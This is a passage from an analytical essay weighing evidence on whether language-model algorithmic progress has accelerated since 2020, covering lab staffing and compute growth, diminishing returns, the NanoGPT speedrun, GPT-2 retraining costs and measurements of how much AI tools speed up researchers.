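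The training-run figures cover final runs, not experiments, and the earlier figure starts from AlexNet, which a graduate student trained on two graphics cards. Fast growth is easier from such a small base. OpenAI's spending rose from $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017 to nearly $7 billion on all compute in 2024, an average of about 2.6 times a year. The recent pace of about 3 times a year is only slightly faster, and the earlier period includes several years after 2020.

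Anthropic's growth looks more like an acceleration, but new companies often grow quickly at first. Some of its growth also came from OpenAI, whose former employees founded it. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's headcount but not to the world's research on language models.

Work on language models probably grew faster after 2020 than AI research as a whole, since people moved into it from other areas, but it may not have grown faster than it did before 2020. If a field grows from 5 researchers to 30 in three years, it grows about 1.8 times a year. If it then grows from 30 to 1,080 in the next six years, its growth rate is the same, although it adds 25 people in the first period and more than a thousand in the second.

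Staff and compute can also be combined into a single rough index. The index here assumes that the two matter equally, that research staff grow as fast as total staff, that spending on experiment compute grows as fast as total spending, and that each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing every year. OpenAI's research input then grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year and Anthropic's by about 3.9. If r is 1, efficiency is predicted to grow by the same factors. These are compatible with steady progress at around 3 times a year, so the present size of the research effort does not imply a recent speed-up.

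In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that the public should be able to see how AI companies allocate their compute. Regular figures would show whether the compute used for experiments grows faster from now on, but they would not cover the years before 2020, when the companies were small and nobody kept such records.

### Duplicated work and experiments that must wait

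More researchers and more experiments produce at least some additional improvements, and nobody argues that OpenAI would have progressed as quickly with its 2020 staff. It is unclear how much an extra researcher adds when there are already thousands.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks that people can do at the same time, and can then combine the results. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as much of everything, but a laboratory that doubles its researchers gains almost nothing if the new researchers repeat the work of the others.

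A λ below 1 already allows for some waste of this kind. Trammell objects that the standard equation still has no ceiling. However many researchers a company has, doubling them speeds up progress by the same proportion, so with enough people efficiency could double in ten minutes. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. They have to identify a possible improvement, build it and test it, usually several times, and these steps take time however many engineers there are. He therefore proposes that effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the "parallelization technology" for dividing and coordinating it. Better simulators and better ways of organising teams raise the ceiling, but developing them also takes research.

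AI research has sequential steps of the same kind. If an experiment runs for three weeks and its result determines the next one, a team can complete about 17 rounds a year, whether it has ten members or a thousand. More chips let the team run more experiments in each round, but with diminishing gains. Suppose a team tests several designs for one component and can use only the best. If the quality of the designs follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it. Ten times the experiments therefore give about 1.6 times the improvement over an average design.

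Researchers also have to coordinate, which means avoiding duplicate plans, learning from one another's results and spreading themselves over the promising directions. This gets harder as a company grows, and a company that grows more than fivefold in 21 months also has to train most of its staff while they work.

These limits are real, but they are weaker evidence about the years since 2020 than they may appear. Trammell is mainly concerned with a future in which AI systems do the research and their number explodes. He thinks that in the past, the tools for working in parallel have usually improved fast enough, and a shortage of research input has more often held technology back. If he is right, most of the hiring since 2020 sped up research at the time, as the standard equation implies.

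Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model with less compute, and measuring how far each group gets in the same fixed period. If every group starts from the same methods, the experiment can separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find as a field advances. Company histories can't separate these effects because headcount and difficulty have risen together.

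### Experiments that need compute

Many ideas for better training cannot be judged on a small model. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look bad at small scale but good at large scale. Reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, so a researcher who tried it in 2019 might have dropped a very good idea. A company with many researchers and few chips will therefore have many ideas that it cannot properly test.

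How much this matters depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula that economists use for such cases. With equal weights on labour L and experiment compute K, it is

effective input = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A negative ρ means that each input is of limited use without the other. If ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effective input by a factor of 1.4. Having ten times as many researchers raises it by a factor of 2.8, and having a hundred times as many raises it by a factor of 6. An unlimited number would raise it by a factor of 2^5, or 32, in line with Forethought's ceiling of about 30 times the current pace. But −0.2 is an assumption, and the ceiling is very sensitive to it. If ρ were −0.4, the ceiling would be less than 6.

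Spending on compute has grown faster than staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the average researcher probably has far more compute than a few years ago. But a convincing test also has to be larger than it used to be, because it has to resemble the model the company plans to train. Whether researchers can run more of these tests depends on how fast the experiment budget grows compared with the largest training runs.

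On that measure, conditions at OpenAI seem to have improved after GPT-4. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the company's largest training runs grew 4.7 times a year. Its spending on compute grew about 2.6 times a year on average from 2017 to 2024, or perhaps 3.7 times after allowing for better chips, so a test at one-tenth of full scale probably took up a growing share of the budget. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, training compute grew only 1.6 times a year, while the R&D compute budget rose 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, before allowing for better chips. Researchers could then run more tests close to full scale. This is the best reason in the spending figures to think that extra research input sped up progress in 2024 and 2025. It rests on one company and several uncertain estimates, but it is consistent with capabilities rising quickly in that period without much growth in training compute.

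The improvement may not last. Epoch AI expects each larger generation of data centres to take longer to build, and expects that compute for experiments may become harder to obtain. Companies could keep their training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, but that would leave less compute for experiments.

### Secrecy between companies

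Adding up the researchers at all the leading companies overstates the research input behind any one model. If five companies employ 1,000 researchers each and share nothing, each company benefits only from the work of its own 1,000, much of which duplicates work at the others. In 2020 OpenAI published its scaling laws and a detailed account of GPT-3, which anyone could build on. The leading companies now keep most of their training methods secret, so the useful input has probably grown less than the total number of researchers.

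However, secrecy is far from complete. Denain and Wu note that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that rivals can work out from a model's behaviour how its developer built it. Some rivals also use distillation, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do so.

If followers save on experiments by learning from the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share of 23 per cent, compared with OpenAI's 10 per cent, fits this, but Z.ai's 12 per cent does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12 per cent without them. Three companies are too few to show how much followers learn from leaders. Such learning also mainly helps followers catch up, rather than speeding progress at the frontier.

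### The effect of working on one kind of model

Someone who believes in a speed-up can reply that the number of researchers doesn't reflect how much more useful their work has become. In the 2010s AI researchers were spread over image classifiers, game-playing programs, translation and many other systems, and a trick that helped one often did nothing for the others. Today most of them work on large transformers. Once published, a better rule for adjusting parameters can help nearly everyone who trains a language model, and thousands of researchers use the same tools, chips and tests.

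This is a reasonable point, and a count of researchers would not reflect it. In the equation, it means that δ has risen, but a one-off rise in δ has the same effect as a one-off increase in staff. If concentration made every researcher twice as productive, progress would be twice as fast at first but only 14 per cent faster after two of the former doubling times (with λ and β again at 1). Concentration would have to keep increasing to sustain the faster rate, and it can't do so for long once most of the field works on the same thing. The same is true of people moving in from other areas. If the share of AI researchers who work on language models rose from 10 to 80 per cent over six years, this would multiply research input by an extra 1.4 a year, and after that it could add almost nothing. An effect of this kind could well have made progress faster around 2023 without making it faster in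 2026.

Concentration also has a drawback, because people who work on the same design with the same tools tend to have the same ideas. Trammell makes this point about AIs that do research, whose copies have similar biases, and suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. Human researchers vary more, but the risk is similar. The transformer, which accounts for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could trace, came out of work on machine translation when LSTMs were the standard design for language. Fewer people are now in a position to find its successor if that also comes from outside the main line of work.

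## The argument that the easy gains came early

Research input has grown enormously since 2020, but each improvement may also take more research than it did then. Byrnes gave this reason, in the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, for doubting that progress is much faster now.

1. Some improvements take much less work to find than others.
2. Researchers tend to find the easy ones first.
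3. Each further gain of a given size therefore costs more work than the last.
4. Researchers around 2020 got more progress from a given amount of work, so the larger effort since then must make up for that loss before it can make progress any faster.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain because researchers can't tell in advance which improvements will be easy. Even if the first three steps are right, progress may be faster now, because effort may have grown enough to more than make up for the loss.

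### Harder ideas and steady growth

Early economic models of research implied that a country with more researchers should grow faster. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that this had not happened. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) explains that US growth has been fairly constant for a hundred years or more, while the number of researchers has risen greatly. To account for this, Jones proposed the model behind the previous section's equation, in which ideas can get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

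One country's growth rate is weak evidence, since something else could have cancelled out the effect of the extra researchers. So in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked at separate industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years. The number of researchers behind it has risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in the industry has fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year.

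These figures also show that the difficulty rose slowly. In logarithmic terms, chip density grew about 35 per cent a year and the number of researchers about 7 per cent, so r, the returns to research, was about 5. Each doubling of density took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before, an increase chip companies could afford for decades.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as it was at the start, so the next doubling is a much larger absolute increase than the first. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it makes little difference here because the yearly factor for language models is also proportional.

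The rate of progress can hold steady or even rise while gains become harder to find. Suppose a 1 per cent gain took 10 days of work in 2020 and takes 200 days now. Each researcher is a twentieth as productive, but if the field does 60 times as much work, it progresses three times as fast.

### How quickly AI research gets harder

The best data on software come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the records of Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured research input by the number of tests. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

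Epoch AI also made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. The median was above 1 in all four fields, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them. Epoch AI had only one average rate of progress for each field, and it measured research input by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy is much lower, about 0.32.

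Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made two estimates for language models. The first uses the number of published papers as the research input and gives an r above 1, with a wide interval. The second uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, spending on compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, and Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency grew by 1.1, which is a yearly factor of 3. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget. Then

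r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The same formula gives an r of 2.0 with Ho's later guess of 10 times a year, and 0.45 with Amodei's figure of 1.68. Each result is only as reliable as the yearly rate used. The method also assumes a constant rate, so it can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

The measures of input are weak too. Counting language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in the transformer, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Counting one company's staff and compute leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, in which case total input has too, and the true r is higher. But Ho argues in his newsletter for Epoch AI that part of the measured efficiency gain came from larger training runs. Crediting that part to research makes r look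 too high.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. That range is too wide to settle the argument. If efficiency triples every year for six years, it rises 729-fold, and keeping up that pace requires research input to grow by a factor of 729^(1/r).

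| r | Source of the value | Growth in research input needed, 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Computer chips | 4 times |
| 2 | Ho and Whitfill's formula at 10 times a year | 27 times |
| 1.2 | Forethought's median | 243 times |
| 0.96 | Ho and Whitfill's formula at 3 times a year | about 960 times |
| 0.83 | Chess | about 2,800 times |

OpenAI's research input grew about 2.7-fold a year by the rough index in the previous section, or nearly 390-fold if that rate lasted all six years. That is more than enough to sustain the pace if r is 1.2, but not if r is 0.96.

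Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group improves its methods. A direct test of the easy-gains argument would give similar teams the best methods of 2018, 2020 and 2024 and compare how far each team gets with the same effort. But today's researchers already know what people discovered after 2018. AI models have the same problem. When METR (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 start from a 2024 version of some training code, the model proposed improvements it had memorized from later versions.

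### The large gains by date

If the easy gains came early, the largest improvements might be expected to cluster before 2020. The table lists the best-documented ones.

| Date | Improvement | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Transformer instead of LSTM | 6 to 26 times in small tests, thousands of times if extrapolated to large runs |
| 2022 | Chinchilla scaling | Almost none at 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 10 times at 2 × 10²³ |
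| Early 2020s | Wide use of mixture-of-experts | 2 to 20 times |
| 2024 | Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2024 | Reasoning training | About 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100 |

The transformer is by far the largest gain if the extrapolation is right, and it came first. But the table has no large new gain between 2018 and 2021, when easy gains were supposedly plentiful. Reasoning training, one of the newest entries, was as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The table probably leaves out some recent gains, since companies now keep most of their methods secret.

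The size of a gain doesn't show how much work it took, though. The paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, while the companies that developed reasoning training employed hundreds or thousands of people. Gains per researcher have almost certainly fallen. It is hard to say how far, because the eight authors were a small and lucky part of a field in which many others tried ideas that failed.

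### A contest with a fixed target

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a much more detailed record. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. They all use the same text and eight chips of the same type, so none of the improvement comes from better hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations.

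The first two rows below use the list of records in Jordan (2024), *Modded-NanoGPT*. The last row uses the total from METR (2026), which classified the first 77 records.

| Records | Period | Training time | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | May to November 2024 | 45 to 5.0 minutes | 18% |
| 12 to 20 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.0 to 3.0 minutes | 6% |
| 21 to 77 | February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.0 to 1.4 minutes | 1.3% |

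Gains in the NanoGPT speedrun contest shrank quickly at first, much as the argument predicts. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a further 20 per cent fall in the record over three months, after the contest had seemed finished at eight months. From early 2025 the gains from new records no longer shrank steadily. By June 2026 the record was 77 seconds, according to Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), a page that collects a researcher's posts.

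In July, METR estimated how much work the records had taken. Up to record 19, contributors spent about 330 hours and made training 14 times as fast. Over the next 15 months, they spent about 1,300 hours and sped it up by only a further factor of 2.3. The labour cost of a 1 per cent improvement rose from about $200 to about $2,500.

Much of that jump reflects a change in the kind of work people were doing. In METR's April classification, nearly all of the first 20 records applied or adapted techniques from elsewhere, and only one, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later records. An invented improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1 per cent gain as an imported one, because other researchers have already done most of the work behind an imported technique. The first contributors had an advantage because more unused knowledge was available when they started.

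Developers of language models could also borrow techniques from the rest of AI in 2020, and they have more to borrow as researchers in other areas publish new work. Rotary encoding, one of the techniques behind the second record, did not exist in 2020. Neither did FlexAttention, a software tool that cut the time by 30 per cent in record 12.

#### Costs after the first rush

After contributors had used up most of the ready-made techniques, each further 1 per cent gain still took roughly 16 hours of work while training speed doubled. In Jones's equation, this makes β close to zero, meaning that improvements were not getting harder to find. METR finds this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

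The evidence that the effort required stayed flat is also weak. METR interviewed two contributors about six records, and for the full set it had an AI model estimate the hours from the published code and discussion. The model's estimates matched the contributors' reports poorly. For one record, the model estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. The contributors also said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, which published code usually leaves out. If failures became more common, this method could miss the rise in effort. The contributors' tools and intuition improved, but good ideas became scarcer, and neither contributor got faster at finding improvements.

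Results from a separate track of the contest, where entrants can change little except the rule for adjusting parameters, also suggest that gains have become scarce. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents did about 10,000 training runs, and the better one cut the number of training steps by only 2 per cent, from 2,990 to 2,930. However, a person choosing experiments carefully might have needed far fewer runs.

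The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, so some of its records may matter little for large models. Jordan concedes that several of the methods are unlikely to scale. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that he trained using the October 2024 methods reached GPT-2's score on one benchmark 2.5 times as cheaply as an earlier reproduction of GPT-2. At the original size, the methods had made training about 3.5 times as fast. Most of the gain therefore carried over to a model 12 times as large, but the leading companies' models are much larger than that.

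### The cost of retraining GPT-2

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell from $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year according to *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026). This comparison covers a longer period and includes years close to 2020. Karpathy had also reproduced the largest GPT-2 model for $672 in mid-2024, so the rate of decline before then can be compared with the rate since.

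Gundlach attributes the drop between 2019 and 2024 to cheaper hardware (a factor of about 10), fewer operations (about 3), and fuller use of the chips (a little over 2). Measured in doublings, cheaper hardware accounts for more than half of the drop. Gundlach warns that the prices and the estimate of GPT-2's training compute could be off by a factor of four.

Karpathy used the same type of chip from 2024 to 2026. At the machine price in his 2026 calculation, $24 an hour, the 2024 run would have cost $576.

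| | 2019 to mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 64 times | 8 times |
| Cheaper hardware | about 10 times | none |
| Everything else | about 6 times | about 8 times |
| Everything else, per year | 1.4 times | nearly 4 times |

On these figures, software improved much faster after 2024 than before, the opposite of what the easy-gains argument predicts. But Karpathy's 2024 run stayed close to GPT-2's design and left out many improvements that researchers had published since GPT-2. Speedrun contributors then added these improvements within months, and Karpathy used many of the contest's methods in nanochat. The dates in the table therefore show when somebody applied an improvement to GPT-2, which can be years after its discovery. The two runs also had to match GPT-2 on different tests.

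Gundlach spreads the speedrun's gains over the whole period since 2019, which gives about 1.6 times a year with the data held fixed and about 2.2 times if better use of data is included. These are seven-year averages, so they don't show whether progress was faster in 2020 or in 2025. Parker Whitfill gets nearly the same yearly figure for savings in operations. But according to METR's April post, Whitfill puts the total speed-up since 2019 on fixed hardware at 707 times, while Gundlach puts the total reduction in cost at about 75 times.

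The improvements continued past $73. On the *nanochat* leaderboard, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 3.04 hours on 29 January 2026 to 2.76 hours a week later. By 14 March it was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. One of the steps after 2.76 hours was just a switch to a different collection of training text. Seven years after GPT-2, at least one improvement still took very little work to apply, though somebody else had already assembled the text.

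### Where new easy gains come from

People who think progress has sped up can accept that any one line of research gets harder and still deny that the whole field does. They have three main replies.

One objection is that researchers in 2020 lacked the compute to find some of the gains that now look easy. Chinchilla scaling fits this well. Byrnes suggests that it came late because the mistake it corrected mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding that mistake required training many large models.

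Muon is a good counterexample to the second step of the argument. *modded nanogpt remixed* finds that replacing Adam, the standard optimizer, with Muon cuts the training time of a well-tuned small transformer from 10 minutes 15 seconds to 6 minutes 7 seconds. Nobody had found this large gain in the seven years since the transformer. A speedrun attempt in 2024 took less than half an hour on eight chips, so a well-funded laboratory could have tested Muon years earlier. One of the contributors METR interviewed said that ideas, not compute, limited progress in the speedrun contest. However, Muon's inventors drew on theoretical work from 2024, so the idea may not have been easy to reach in 2020.

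Another reply is that old ideas become more valuable as training runs grow. But OpenAI's runs grew more slowly after GPT-4, so this is a poor explanation for faster progress in 2024 and 2025.

The best-supported reply is that new kinds of training bring new easy gains. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter observes that whenever progress seemed about to slow over the past five years, companies found a new "mini-paradigm", such as training on human feedback, reinforcement learning in simulated tasks, or having the model think longer when it answers. The clearest case is reasoning training, which arrived seven years after the transformer and gave companies a new set of methods to improve.

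But new areas don't necessarily make progress faster than before. Suppose each new area improves efficiency tenfold in its first two years, another twofold in the next two, and not at all after that. If a new area opens every four years, efficiency improves 2.1-fold a year on average. If one opens every two years, it improves 4.5-fold a year. The rate rises only if new areas open more often or yield more than earlier ones did. In 2020 very large pre-training runs were also a new area, and researchers had hardly begun to explore how best to do them. Reasoning training may have replaced those opportunities without adding to them.

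It also has its own easy gains to use up. The reader who described the mini-paradigms thinks many of them are approaching diminishing returns. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that capability growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown up to September 2026. Companies may have avoided one by finding more easy gains in training data or newer forms of post-training, or by using much more compute. Only finding more easy gains would count against the argument that they came early.

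## How much AI tools speed up researchers

Even if improvements take more work to find now than in 2020, AI tools could make up for it by letting each researcher do more. Around 2020, they gave almost no such help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's early years, from 2021 to 2023, as people writing code and documents on laptops. Anthropic's researchers now hand hours of work at a time to AI agents that write, run and correct code. Research staff and spending on chips were already growing fast before 2020, but help from AI is new, so any speedup it provides today is a change since 2020.

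### What counts as uplift

AI uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise what a researcher gets done in a given time. "Gets done" is hard to define, but Ryan Greenblatt gives a precise definition of uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026. The uplift is X if a company would be indifferent between keeping all its AI tools and trading them for a staff that works X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Having X times as many people would be worth less, since they would have to divide up the work and coordinate.

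Other measures can give much larger numbers for the same week's work. Suppose a researcher used to do 40 hours of work a week. With AI, she finishes that work in 30 hours and spends the other 10 building charts and tools for viewing her data. These extras would have taken 120 hours by hand, so she would never have made them, and they help the project about as much as 16 hours of her usual work. Repeating her week without AI would take 160 hours, four times as long, and her output of code may have risen tenfold. But the value of her week has risen only from 40 hours' worth of her usual work to 56, so the uplift is 1.4.

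### Controlled trials

The strongest evidence comes from two randomised trials by METR. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers thought that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

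METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The 47 new recruits needed 4 per cent less time. The intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the first group, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the second, so both results are consistent with no effect.

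These results probably understate the gain, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks can greatly reduce the measured speedup. Suppose AI saves a developer 10 per cent of the time on 80 hours of tasks and 90 per cent on another 20 hours. The developer is then 1.35 times as fast overall, but if they submit only the first 80 hours of tasks, the measured speedup will be 1.1 times.

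METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

TFD's outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates that AI sped developers up by 6 per cent overall, and by only 12 per cent even on tasks they had predicted it would shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25 per cent faster. These estimates don't show how much time AI saved on the tasks that developers withheld, which may have been the ones where it saved the most.

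Neither trial covers AI researchers or the models of 2026. Researchers at a leading company have better tools than the volunteers had, and often earlier access to new models, but they also do much work besides coding. So we can't infer the present speedup at Anthropic or OpenAI from these trials. Their most useful result may be the gap between participants' perceived and actual speed.

### Records of code

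Anthropic reports that lines of code merged (accepted into the company's shared codebase) per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was merging, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

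Anthropic says the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do it. The company also reports that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

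The number of lines of code doesn't measure how hard the work was. Epoch AI tried to correct for this in a July 2026 study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose source code is public. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each of about 7,500 accepted changes. Epoch AI added up the estimated hours for each day one of 41 core contributors worked.

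| Quarter | Days of work observed | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer working by hand could do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so the last column is hard to explain without AI. The first row covers only 101 days, so its 2 per cent is just two days. The clear rise comes in 2026, when Anthropic's output also rose fastest. Because the two companies' records rose together, it is less likely that either reflects a change within one company in how people count or submit code.

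The estimated hours are still rough, and on a typical change the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI regards its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. Codex is also a product whose contributors mostly write software for users, and they can become much faster at that without anyone finding a better way to train a model.

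### What researchers say about themselves

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true increase was somewhat lower but finds the general claim plausible.

Greenblatt thinks a true uplift of 4x is very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He complains that Anthropic had made almost nothing public about how it ran the poll, including the exact question and how long people spent on it. Someone may answer 4x because last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even if some of them were tasks nobody would have done without AI. Greenblatt believes Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some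 detail would put the uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Greenblatt also finds the figure of 4 hard to reconcile with another of Anthropic's statements. The company estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt estimates that about 5 would be enough. Either Anthropic has a very different view of how research works, or the 4 measures something other than uplift in his sense. In a separate post, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of very little value.

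These are good reasons to discount the figure of 4, but Greenblatt's 1.55 is an outsider's judgement, and he has no data of his own to support it. Anthropic also asked about projects that people would have worked on regardless, which should have excluded some of the low-value extra work if respondents paid attention to that wording.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. When asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, respondents gave median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap could arise because people use AI for many things that are quick to do with it but don't matter much.

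Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the developers who had felt faster while working more slowly. Seven people claimed a gain of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, around the time when METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the contrast gives some reason to doubt what respondents remember.

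The same respondents put the gain at a factor of 2 in March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. This rise matters more than the level for the rate of algorithmic progress, because the effect of a one-off boost to research labour fades as improvements get harder to find. The rise adds as much research labour as expanding the staff by a further 54 per cent. OpenAI's headcount was growing about 1.7-fold a year in 2025, so a rise of this size would nearly double the growth rate of its research labour. Respondents expected the gain to reach only 2.5 by March 2027, a smaller proportional rise.

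### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the uplift from Anthropic's code figures instead of asking people. He treats a researcher's output as a product of coding and everything else, such as planning, reading results and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β).

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises 8-fold and the other work doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the middle of the answers people give him, so output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

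The formula also assumes a fixed value for how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, but nobody knows the true value. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula that lets this vary, and the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. It changes so little because researchers can shift their time between coding and other work. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they will code less as coding gets faster, so producing eight times the code implies an enormous speed-up per hour, perhaps 23-fold, and frees a lot of time for thinking. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day coding, and a speed-up of about 5-fold is enough to explain the same increase in code. The two cases happen to give almost the same uplift when the increase in code is near 7.4-fold, but would differ more for much larger or smaller increases.

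The result depends far more on β and on what a line of code is worth.

| Assumption | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Half of time on coding, every line worth as much as before | 2.83 |
| A third of time on coding | 2.0 |
| AI speeds up routine code much more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do a job | 1.84 to 2.08 |
| Only 2.5 times as much real code | 1.6 |

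The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's first trial, where developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57, and it concerns models from early 2025. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

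Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to drawing so much from one number. He says the argument fails if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, because Anthropic would then be producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The last row of the table shows why. Kwa gives examples of low-value code from METR, including a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete redo of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress, but they may write more code simply because it has become fun.

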